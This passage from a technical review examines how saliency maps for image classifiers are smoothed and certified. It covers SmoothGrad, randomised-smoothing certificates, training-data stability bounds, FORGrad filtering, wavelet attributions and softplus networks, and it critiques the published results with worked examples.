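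The bound does not hold for the average of a finite number of copies, which is what a program computes in practice. If the program uses the same 50 noise draws for every input, each copy of $|x|$ contributes a slope of −1 or 1, so the average changes in steps of 0.04, and an arbitrarily small change in the input can cause a step. If the program draws fresh noise each time, two runs on the same input near zero typically differ by about 0.2, more than the 0.16 by which the exact slope moved. Sarpong and Commey therefore claim this kind of stability for SmoothGrad only "in expectation".

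### Certificates for the highest-scoring pixels

A user who wants a numerical guarantee also needs to know $L$, and computing such constants exactly is intractable for large networks, as *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) points out. The way around this is to limit the scores in the map instead of the model's gradient. If a map gives pixel $i$ a score between 0 and 1 for every input, its smoothed score $\bar h_i$ satisfies

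$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x+\delta)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x)\big)\Big| \le \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal distribution, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an image change of length 0.03 can lower a smoothed score of 0.8 to 0.71 at worst, for any network.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, turned this into a certificate for saliency maps. They extended a guarantee for classifiers from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), in which the classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. For saliency maps, the certificate promises a minimum overlap between the $K$ highest-scoring pixels before and after any change of length at most $\rho$, including one that an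 attacker has chosen. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Compute a map with scores between 0 and 1 for each of $q$ noisy copies, and average the maps.
2. Calculate a margin $c$ such that, with 95% confidence, every average is within $c$ of its exact value.
3. Sort the averages, writing $\tilde h_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest.
4. Find the largest $i$ up to $K$ for which

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde h_{[i]} - c\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde h_{[2K-i]} + c\big) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

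At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels then remain in the top $K$. The 2 on the right accounts for one score falling while the other rises. The rank $2K - i$ comes from a counting argument. If fewer than $i$ of the original top $K$ pixels remained, more than $K - i$ newcomers would have entered the top $K$, and at least one of them would have started below rank $2K - i$. But the inequality guarantees that the original top $i$ pixels all still score at least as high as that newcomer, so they must be in the top $K$ too, which is a contradiction.

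Suppose $K = 100$, $\sigma = 0.1$, and the 60th and 140th largest scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If these scores were exact, at least 60 of the top 100 pixels would stay in the top 100 after any change to the image within a radius of 0.029. With 8,192 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour image, each score has a margin of error of 0.031, and the radius shrinks to 0.020. With the usual 50 copies, the margin is 0.395, so the two scores could be in the opposite order and there is no certificate. The certificate compares the computed map with the exact map of the changed image, so if the user also computes that second map from a finite sample, the certificate doesn't cover the added sampling error.

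### What a certified radius allows

Levine and colleagues tested ordinary SmoothGrad with absolute gradients, scaling each map so that its largest score was 1. The guaranteed overlap was practically zero, even with 8,192 copies. For SmoothGrad-Squared, the best guarantee was 0.00023 of the top $K$, or about 7 of the 30,106 highest-scoring colour values. Scaling by the maximum probably leaves most scores close to zero, with gaps between them too small to certify.

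Their replacement, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the highest-scoring fraction of each noisy map (say 10%) to 1 and everything else to 0 before averaging. A smoothed score of 0.8 then means the pixel was in the top 10% in 80% of the copies. This method gave useful certificates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.03. A milder version, which clips the top 1% of scores to 1 and keeps intermediate values, did almost as well. Without any clipping, the guarantees were nearly worthless again, which supports the explanation that a few extreme scores make them weak.

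A radius of 0.03 is very small. Within it, an attacker could change one colour value by about 8 grey levels, or 58 of the 150,528 values by one grey level each. A radius of 1 would allow changes of about 8 grey levels in 1,000 values.

Levine and colleagues also prove a guarantee for single pixels. If a pixel's median rank over the noisy copies is within the top 10%, it stays within a certified rank after any allowed change. Their formula places that rank at the top 46% for $\sigma = 0.1$, a radius of 0.03 and 8,192 copies. Even with unlimited copies and a negligible radius, it would be the top 20%.

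A map without a certificate can still be stable. When the researchers attacked maps of CIFAR-10 images, SmoothGrad-Squared held up about as well as the clipped version of Sparsified SmoothGrad, and both held up much better than ordinary SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad-Squared had near-zero certificates on ImageNet. The researchers also found their certificate loose for the larger attacks in this test. The true stability lies between the certified level and the level measured under attack, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

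Other certificates guarantee different things. For ReLU networks, Lee and co-authors calculated a radius within which the network stays linear, so the raw gradient map does not change. Their method needs access to the network's structure, while Levine and colleagues' method works for any map with bounded scores. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages over uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise and bounds the change in the whole map. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers select as responsible for some behaviour.

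### Certifying each pixel

One overlap figure for a whole map does not tell the user which pixels to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one at a time. They mark the top $K$% of pixels in each noisy map as important and the rest as unimportant, then check how often each pixel gets the same label. If the label's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the pixel gets a certificate with radius

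$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the pixel grey. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to change 650 of them by one grey level. The largest radius tested was 0.22. A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius but also makes the labels vary more, so fewer pixels pass.

The formula follows from the earlier bound on smoothed scores. A probability above $\tau$ cannot fall below one half until the image has moved by $R$, so the majority label cannot flip from important to unimportant within that distance. The method's output for the pixel can still change to an abstention. If a pixel is important in 76% of the noisy copies, moving the image by 0.09 could lower the figure to 54%, and a new run would then abstain. The theorem that Anani and colleagues borrow from work on image segmentation,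 under which the output stays the same, is therefore slightly too strong.

They used 100 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. At $\tau = 0.95$, no method had any certified pixels, because 100 copies are too few to certify a pixel at that confidence level. A pixel whose true probability is 0.95 has a 0.6% chance of getting the same label in all 100 copies, which is more than the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows.

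On 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, the number of certified pixels varied widely among twelve saliency methods. Among the methods that score pixels directly, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RISE had the most. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules that preserve its total. RISE applies 6,000 random masks to the image, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image. Raw gradients, Guided Backpropagation, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels on ResNet-18. RISE may have done well partly because its masks start as coarse 6 × 6 grids, which cannot produce fine speckle. Certifying one RISE map takes about 600,000 passes through the network.

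When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the last convolutional layer and enlarged them, raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation rose to having more certified pixels than any other method on ResNet-18. But their maps were almost constant grids, and in mosaics of four photographs they located the right photograph no better than chance. A more likely cause than max-pooling, which the researchers blame, is that ResNet-18 averages each feature map over all positions just before classification, which gives every position the same gradient. Like a map of all ones, these maps are certified because they barely change when the input does.

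The mosaic test can also mislead in the other direction. At the input layer, raw gradients had the best certified localisation on ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.10, even though hardly any pixels had certificates. The score is a ratio among only the pixels certified as important, so a few well-placed ones were enough to produce the best result.

### Certificates for the prediction

Related certificates cover the property mentioned earlier, that the prediction stays the same when more features are added to an explanation. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove that forms of this property hold if the model's output changes little when single features are hidden or revealed. To get such a model, they multiply the features by random zeros and ones and average the outputs, instead of adding Gaussian noise.

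Suppose the random masks keep each feature with probability 0.2. Revealing one more feature changes an average class probability by at most 0.2, because the mask hides that feature in 80% of cases. If the leading class averages 0.8 and the runner-up 0.2, one added feature leaves at worst 0.6 against 0.4, so the prediction does not change. Two added features could reverse the order. Keeping fewer features lets the prediction withstand more additions, but the classifier then has to recognise images from very little information.

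*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* criticises earlier certificates for relying on such heavy smoothing and being too conservative. Its "soft" stability is the share of random additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Sampling can estimate this share for any model without smoothing the model. By a standard inequality, 738 random additions are enough to estimate the share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features the input has. The guarantee covers typical additions, so even when the share is 0.95, an attacker can look for the 5% that change the prediction. The paper also finds that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing.

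*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* argues that explanations need their own certificates, and proposes certifying a lower bound on faithfulness and an upper bound on instability.

### Stability to the training data

Ye and Farnia instead use Stein's lemma to bound how much a map depends on the training data. They consider two networks whose training sets differ in one example. For a given image, they measure how far each network's map is from the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected difference between these two distances, over all such pairs of training sets and all images.

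The two training runs are identical until one of them draws the example that differs. After that, the weights drift apart, and the maps with them. For the raw gradient map, Ye and Farnia obtain

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \le U = \frac{1+\beta c}{n-1}\,(2cL_w)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\; T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}\;\Gamma.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $T$ is the number of training steps, and the step size at step $t$ is at most $c/t$. The constant $L_w$ bounds how fast the training loss changes with the weights, and $\beta$ bounds how fast its gradient changes. $\Gamma$ depends on the size of the inputs and on the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The bound falls with more training data and rises with more training steps.

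For SmoothGrad, Stein's lemma limits the map's sensitivity to the weights in the same way as its sensitivity to the image, again with $\sigma$ in the denominator. The bound becomes

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}}(\text{SmoothGrad}) \le U \cdot \left(\frac{A}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}},$$

where $A$ depends only on the layers' norms. The bound falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows.

How fast the bound falls as $\sigma$ grows depends on the exponent. Ye and Farnia's introduction describes an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the formula gives this only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. For ten layers of norm 1, inputs of length at most 1 and $c = 0.1$, their formula allows $\beta$ to be as large as 3,100. The exponent is then 1/311, and doubling $\sigma$ lowers the bound by 0.2%. The real $\beta$ may be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish a large benefit from smoothing.

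They also describe the extra factor as smaller than 1, which requires $\sigma$ to be larger than $A$. For ten layers, $A$ is 0.11 if each layer has norm 1 and 0.0006 if each has norm 2.

### How far smoothing moves the map

Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and the raw map of the same network, over all training sets and images. They prove that, for an input with $m$ values,

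$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}.$$

$\Lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and again depends on the norms of the layers. Noise moves the input by at most $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ on average, so the gradient at a noisy copy differs from the original gradient by at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$ on average. Averaging the gradients over the copies cannot increase this distance, so the averaged gradient satisfies the same bound. For Integrated Gradients, the bound has an extra factor of $3C + 1$, where $C$ is the maximum length of the input.

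This bound can be loose. The slope of the earlier function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ changes at a rate of at most 2,500, so the bound is 2.5 at $\sigma = 0.001$. At $x = 0$, smoothing with this $\sigma$ lowers the slope from 6 to 5.41, a change of 0.59. At $x = \pi/1000$, the slope is exactly 1 before and after smoothing, for every $\sigma$.

For images, the bound quickly exceeds the largest possible distance between the two maps. With ten layers of norm 1, each map has length at most 1, so the two can be at most 2 apart, but the formula gives 524 for a 224 × 224 colour image at $\sigma = 0.15$.

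Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that stability and fidelity trade off. For example, a network that only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices satisfies the assumptions. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so smoothing leaves the map unchanged at every $\sigma$. The fidelity error stays at zero and stability does not improve, even though one bound rises with $\sigma$ and the other falls.

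The assumptions also exclude most networks in use. The theorems cover plain stacks of layers with bounded norms, bounded inputs and shrinking training steps, and noisy images must be rescaled to stay within the norm bound for the originals. The fidelity proof also requires a smooth activation function, which ReLU is not. For $|x|$ at $x = 0.001$, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ moves the slope from 1 to 0.08, and closer to zero even less noise has the same effect, so no finite $\Lambda$ covers this case.

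### Two networks, two halves of ImageNet

The trade-off therefore has to be tested experimentally. Training a new network for every changed example would take too much compute, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate sets of images, using ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, and compared their maps. As $\sigma$ increased, the average $\ell_2$ distance between the two networks' maps fell consistently, while the distance between each smoothed map and its raw map rose.

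The fall in distance overstates the gain in agreement, because smoothing also tends to shrink the scores. SSIM and top-500 overlap are better measures of agreement. Ye and Farnia computed both on 512 ImageNet test images, with 100 noisy copies of each and a $\sigma$ of 15% of the pixel range. The first six rows of the table compare the two ResNet50s mentioned earlier, each trained on its own 500,000 images. The other rows compare published networks with different training recipes or architectures, including Swin-T (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-T (a newer convolutional network).

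| Networks compared | Map | SSIM, raw → smoothed | Top-500 overlap, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training images | Raw gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Different training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Different training images | Gradient × input | 0.264 → 0.323 | 0.092 → 0.154 |
| Different training images | MoreauGrad | 0.621 → 0.785 | 0.118 → 0.156 |
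| Different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Different training images | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 → 0.886 | 0.127 → 0.221 |
| Different recipes (ResNet50) | Raw gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

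The overlap rose in all 18 comparisons that Ye and Farnia report, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. SSIM was less consistent. It fell for Grad-CAM and for Integrated Gradients on Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and did not change for raw gradients on the same two networks. They explain that, for Grad-CAM, noise sometimes changes one network's map greatly and leaves the other's unchanged.

Agreement remains low even after smoothing. An overlap of 0.122 means that the two networks share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57 before smoothing. The best result in any comparison, 0.221 for Grad-CAM++, corresponds to about 181 shared pixels. Someone who uses a single smoothed map to find which pixels matter in the data would still be looking mostly at pixels that fall outside another equally good network's top 500.

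The improvement may be compatible with the earlier seed experiment, even though adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients slightly lowered the signal-to-noise ratio there. That ratio depends on every pixel's score, and smoothing could bring the peaks of two maps closer together without making the rest of the scores agree.

Ye and Farnia also trained ten networks on separate parts of ImageNet and measured the variance and bias of their maps for noise of up to 30% of the pixel range. Variance fell and bias rose as $\sigma$ increased. They define bias as the distance from each network's raw map, so a smoothed map with a large bias could still be more faithful than the raw map for larger changes in the image.

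## Filtering the finished map by spatial frequency

A spatial filter blurs a single saliency map of the original model by averaging neighbouring pixels. It needs no noisy copies of the image and no change to the network. SmoothGrad, given enough noisy copies, instead produces a sharp map of a smoothed version of the model.

### Blurring the map or blurring the model

Two functions of a row of four pixels show how much these operations can differ. The table gives each function's gradient at $x = 0$ before and after smoothing.

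| Function | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Average of each neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $0.01\sin\big(250(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)\big)$ | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 (rounded) | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

The alternating sum is linear, so its gradient is the same for every noisy copy and SmoothGrad does not change it. Its weights flip sign from one pixel to the next, which is the highest spatial frequency a row of pixels can have, so averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the map to zeros. That map is wrong because every pixel has a constant, nonzero effect on the function. The sine's map is flat, so a spatial filter does not change it, but SmoothGrad removes the sine's high frequency in input space.

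In real networks too, blurring the model with SmoothGrad does not reliably blur the map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measure the fine detail in a map by its expected frequency, which is the average spatial frequency weighted by power. SmoothGrad lowered it by 27% on a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, by 6% on a ResNet50 and by less than 1% on a vision transformer.

The two operations may still partly overlap on photographs. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that features with high spatial frequency are more likely to have high input-space frequency for the model.

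### FORGrad step by step

FORGrad, short for "Fourier reparation of the gradient", is a spatial filter for gradient-based maps. It comes from Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient strikes back*, an earlier version of *Saliency Strikes Back*. For an image of $W \times H$ pixels and a cut-off $\kappa$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the raw gradient $g$ of the class score.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites $g$ as a sum of waves running across the image, and arrange the coefficients with the slowest waves in the centre.
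3. Keep the coefficient at position $(i, j)$ if $|i - W/2| \le \kappa$ and $|j - H/2| \le \kappa$, and set all others to zero.
4. Apply the inverse transform to get the filtered gradient $g_\kappa$.
5. Build the map from $g_\kappa$ as usual, for example by taking absolute values or multiplying by the image.

With $\kappa = 10$ and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the filter keeps 441 of 50,176 coefficients, and the finest stripes left in the gradient repeat every 22 pixels. The sharp cut-off turns a single bright pixel into a blob with fainter bands beside it, the strongest about a fifth as high as the peak and opposite in sign. Taking absolute values makes these bands look like real importance. A Gaussian blur would avoid the bands.

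The order of filtering and taking absolute values also matters. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1 over a patch of fur, filtering first gives zero and makes the patch look unimportant, while taking absolute values first gives 1 and makes it look important. On a ResNet50, Muzellec and colleagues got higher scores for most methods when they filtered the gradient than when they filtered the finished map. For SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient raised insertion minus deletion (higher is better) from 0.23 to 0.37, while filtering the map raised it to 0.32. Averaging over noisy copies and filtering are both linear, so swapping them cannot by itself change the result. The gap between 0.37 and 0.32 must come from absolute values, different cut-offs or different noise draws.

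To choose $\kappa$, they try evenly spaced cut-offs, from no filtering to almost complete filtering, and keep the one with the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score. In the 2023 version, they did this on 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

Their theoretical argument assumes that the computed gradient is a true gradient plus noise. If the cut-off keeps all of the true gradient, filtering can only bring the result closer to it. They add that, under their assumptions, SmoothGrad also recovers the true gradient but needs around 700 copies for a close estimate. This argument conflates the two kinds of frequency. SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of a blurred model, and in the alternating sum above it keeps exactly the part that FORGrad would treat as noise. A raw gradient also contains no measurement error for the filter to remove.

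### Gains by method and network

The table shows insertion minus deletion before and after FORGrad, measured on 1,280 ImageNet validation images.

| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.34 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
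| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

The average gain was 0.054 on ResNet50V2, 0.046 on ConvNeXt and 0.019 on the vision transformer. On ResNet50V2, the methods based on squares or variances were already the best of the gradient methods and gained nothing. SmoothGrad gained the most, which makes sense if adding noise to the input leaves much of the spatial speckle in place.

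RISE, which masks the image thousands of times, still scored highest on ResNet50V2 (0.41) and ConvNeXt (0.13). On the transformer, filtered Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher than every other method. FORGrad's practical advantage is speed. On ResNet50V2, 100 filtered gradient maps took 0.89 seconds, while 100 RISE maps took 626 seconds.

Filtering usually made maps less sensitive to small changes in the input. On a stability score where lower is better, the raw gradient improved from 0.67 to 0.53 on ResNet50V2 and from 0.06 to 0.03 on the transformer. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet50V2, the score worsened from 0.72 to 0.76. Some improvement is automatic, because removing Fourier coefficients cannot increase the $\ell_2$ distance between two signed maps. This guarantee does not cover Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by pixel values after the filter.

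μFidelity, which also takes the size of the scores into account, hardly moved. On ResNet50V2 it changed by at most 0.02 for any method, mostly downwards, and on the transformer by at most 0.01. The only large change was for VarGrad on ConvNeXt, from 0.21 to 0.35. The 2023 version had reported clear gains on its fidelity measure, such as 0.08 to 0.19 for SmoothGrad on a ResNet50, where the later figures are 0.45 and 0.44. Such different starting levels suggest that the test itself changed between versions, and the gain did not survive the change.

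### Tuning and scoring on the same measure

FORGrad picks the cut-off that maximises insertion minus deletion, and the main evidence for it is an increase in that same score. The score cannot fall on the tuning images, because leaving the gradient unfiltered is one of the options. Competing methods such as RISE did not get a comparable adjustment.

The gain on this measure looks real. Overfitting is probably not the main problem, because it is hard to overfit 1,000 images with one number per method. Integrated Gradients also fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on ConvNeXt, which could not have happened if the published score came from the same images and the same tuning. However, the measure may still give smooth maps higher scores for reasons unrelated to the model, and choosing the filter by that measure would exploit any such bias.

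Muzellec and colleagues used random maps to test whether the metrics give higher scores to smooth maps. They placed a smooth blob at a random position, then scattered its pixels over the image to make a speckled map. On insertion minus deletion, the blobs scored −0.018 and the speckled maps 0.041, so the measure did not favour smooth maps in this test. The speckled maps also scored much higher on μFidelity, at 0.310 against 0.140 for the blobs, and this bias could hide a real benefit of filtering.

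However, this control doesn't compare smooth and speckled maps that cover the same object, because a blob at a random position usually misses the object, whereas a filtered gradient is concentrated around it. Separate insertion and deletion scores suggest that smoothness may matter in that comparison. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, filtering the raw gradient raised insertion from 0.27 to 0.37 but worsened deletion from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion got worse for five of the seven gradient methods and improved for only one. Almost the entire gain therefore comes from insertion, where a smooth map restores connected patches that the network can recognise instead of the scattered dots restored by a speckled map.

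A blob fixed in the centre of every image would be a harder control. It contains no information about the network, but it would often cover the subject, because photographs usually show their subject near the centre. If the blob scored close to the filtered gradient, we could learn little about the model from the gain.

### What the filter discards

In the prediction test described earlier, Muzellec and colleagues found that a filtered gradient predicts changes in the score almost as well as the full one. Its error for a change $\varepsilon$ is

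$$E_\kappa = \big|\,f(x + \varepsilon) - f(x) - \varepsilon \cdot g_\kappa\,\big|.$$

For each of 1,000 images, the experiment used 100 changes $\varepsilon$ in random directions at each of several sizes. The result held down to $\kappa = 10$. On ConvNeXt and the transformer, replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling it gave errors about ten times as large as those from the most heavily filtered gradient.

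A random direction contains coarse and fine patterns in equal measure, so these changes could in principle reveal a loss. For changes of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the average squared error is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[E_\kappa^2\big] \approx C + \frac{r^2}{d}\,\|g - g_\kappa\|^2,$$

where $C$ comes from the curvature of the function and is the same for every map. With large changes, $C$ dominates and all maps look equally good. With small ones, the test measures how much of the gradient's squared length the filter removed.

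The reported tenfold gap is surprising under this formula, because a gradient of zeros can have ten times the error of the filtered gradient only if the filter removed less than 1% of the squared length. But in pure speckle, 99% of the squared length lies above a cut-off of 10. Either these gradients had very little fine detail, which would leave the filter little to repair, or the reported errors reflect something other than random changes of one fixed size.

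Random changes also reveal little about what a network uses. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a typical random change moves the score about 388 times less than an equally long step along the gradient. Finely textured changes, as noted earlier, are a better test of a filtered gradient. One such change removes from the photograph the frequencies that the filter removes from the gradient. If the class score then drops, the network was using detail that the filtered gradient leaves out. Most ImageNet classifiers would probably lose a lot of confidence on an image reduced to 441 coefficients per colour channel.

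### Wavelets keep the fine scales

A map can separate fine from coarse detail without throwing either away. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, rewrite the image as wavelet coefficients, each of which measures a pattern of a certain size at a certain place. They then take the gradient with respect to these coefficients instead of the pixels. For two pixels and the simplest wavelet, called Haar, the coefficients are

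$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The function $x_1 - x_2$ has a gradient of 0 with respect to the coarse coefficient $s$ and $\sqrt 2$ with respect to the fine coefficient $d$. These wavelet gradients show that the function depends on fine detail at this spot, whereas averaging the pixel gradients would have given zero.

Kasmi and colleagues' Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) can average over noisy images, as SmoothGrad does, or integrate along a path from zero, as Integrated Gradients does. The path version keeps the completeness property. They restrict this claim to smooth wavelets and exclude Haar, but the restriction seems unnecessary because the inverse discrete wavelet transform is linear for every wavelet.

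On 1,000 ImageNet images and an EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier, the path version scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.049 on deletion. Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303, and SmoothGrad 0.129 and 0.119. The lead is very large, but there are reasons for caution:

- The published faithfulness score for the path version is 0.370, although the difference between its insertion and deletion scores is 0.398.
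- Insertion and deletion add or remove "features". If these are wavelet coefficients for WAM and pixels for the other methods, WAM has an advantage, because a few coarse coefficients already produce a recognisable blurred picture.
- Switching between three wavelets left the image scores identical to eight decimal places. Different wavelets divide an image into different patterns, so at least small differences would be expected.

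On audio, WAM led on insertion but had the worst deletion scores of all the methods compared.

Summing the scores at each scale shows how much a network depends on fine detail. Over 1,000 images, a normally trained ResNet gave more weight to fine scales than three ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes. This counts against the view that fine detail is purely an artefact of the architecture. The evidence is indirect, because path scores also reflect how strong each pattern is in the image. Kasmi and colleagues also note that networks with random weights already favour coarse scales, so training does not explain the whole profile.

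An earlier method, from *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023), uses no gradients. It masks sets of wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the image and records how the prediction changes. This directly tests the effect of removing a texture, but requires many passes through the network for each image.

### Superpixels and thresholds

Superpixels are connected regions of similar colour. Pooling a map over them gives all pixels in a region the same score, usually the sum or the mean of their original scores. Sums preserve the map's total, and therefore completeness, but favour large regions. Means do not grow with region size, and averaging 400 independent scores reduces random speckle by a factor of 20. However, a few extreme pixels can give a small region the highest mean.

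The boundaries of the pooled map come from the photograph, not the network. Pooling random noise in this way still produces patches that follow the outlines of objects, so a close fit between map and object is not evidence that the network uses the object. As with FORGrad, the order of steps matters, because alternating positive and negative scores cancel unless the program takes absolute values first.

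Setting small scores to zero makes a map look cleaner without blurring it, but adds nothing to the explanation. An isolated bright pixel remains, while a broad, faint region disappears even if its total importance is greater. Keeping only the top 10% of pixels doesn't change their order, so the first tenth of the deletion and insertion curves stays the same.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) attributes the noise to irrelevant features that the network fails to filter out on the forward pass. Its method, Rectified Gradient, applies a threshold at every layer during backpropagation instead of filtering the finished map, and the paper reports sharper maps that still depend on the class. The result is not the gradient of the score, because the thresholds remove paths that the score depends on. Guided Backpropagation, a special case of the method, fails weight randomisation tests, which is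 a reason not to treat sharpness as evidence of faithfulness.

### The blur built into Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid can represent at most seven full waves across the image, slightly fewer than FORGrad keeps at $\kappa = 10$, so it needs no filter. Enlarging the map ranks the pixels within each cell by interpolating between neighbouring cells, not by anything the network computed about those pixels. This ranking affects the result of a deletion test.

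Blur alone does not make Grad-CAM comparable to a filtered gradient map, because Grad-CAM takes its spatial pattern entirely from the activations and uses the gradient only to weight the feature maps. FORGrad keeps the coarse spatial pattern of the pixel gradient. Smooth maps can also score poorly. Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image, produces smooth maps but scored 0.17 on ResNet50V2, about the same as the raw gradient.

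Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues use the change in expected frequency to estimate the "explanation gap", which is how far a method's map departs from the raw gradient. On the transformer, Grad-CAM lowered expected frequency from 0.222 to 0.181, the largest change of any method tested. For ResNet50, they list expected frequencies of 0.263 for the raw gradient and 1.133 for Grad-CAM, with a gap of 0.130. These figures agree only if 1.133 is a misprint for 0.133.

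The gap compares only the amount of fine detail in the two maps, though they present it as a measure of faithfulness. Moving a map's highlights from the dog to the opposite corner of the picture would leave its expected frequency, and therefore the gap, almost unchanged. They count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for judging saliency maps, which are meant to show where the important pixels are.

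## Smoothing the network instead of the map

SmoothGrad and spatial filters leave the trained network unchanged. Another approach is to train a network whose score varies smoothly with the image, so that its raw gradient map needs no denoising. This would mean replacing the earlier function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ with $f(x) = x$, whose slope is 1 everywhere, for both small and large changes in $x$. But the new slope does not describe the old function, which still has its ripple.

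### The curvature bound

Bhusal and colleagues derive the basic result for a network with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ contains the weights and $H$ is the activation function. Its raw gradient map is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. If the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the map changes by

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = \big|H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x)\big|\,\|w\|.$$

The slope $H'$ cannot change faster than the largest value of $|H''|$, the curvature of the activation function, and $w \cdot x$ changes by at most $\|w\|\,\|x' - x\|$. Therefore

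$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_s |H''(s)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|.$$

The weight norm appears twice because larger weights make the unit's input change faster and also make every score in the map larger.

ReLU has a kink, so its curvature has no finite maximum and the bound says nothing. A common smooth replacement is softplus:

$$H(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta s}\big), \qquad |H''(s)| \le \frac{\beta}{4}$$

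The function bends gently when $\beta$ is small and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 10$ and weights of norm 2, changing the image by 0.01 changes the map by at most 0.1. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ the bound is 10, which is useless because the map is never longer than 2.

For a single ReLU unit, smoothing the network and smoothing the map give the same gradient. Adding Gaussian noise to the image adds Gaussian noise to $w \cdot x$, so SmoothGrad returns exactly the gradient of a unit with a softened ReLU. In deeper networks the two differ, because softening acts on every unit separately.

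The single unit cannot explain why maps change their pattern. All its maps are multiples of $w$, so a change in the image can only make the whole map stronger or weaker. The pattern can change only if several units switch on and off at different points.

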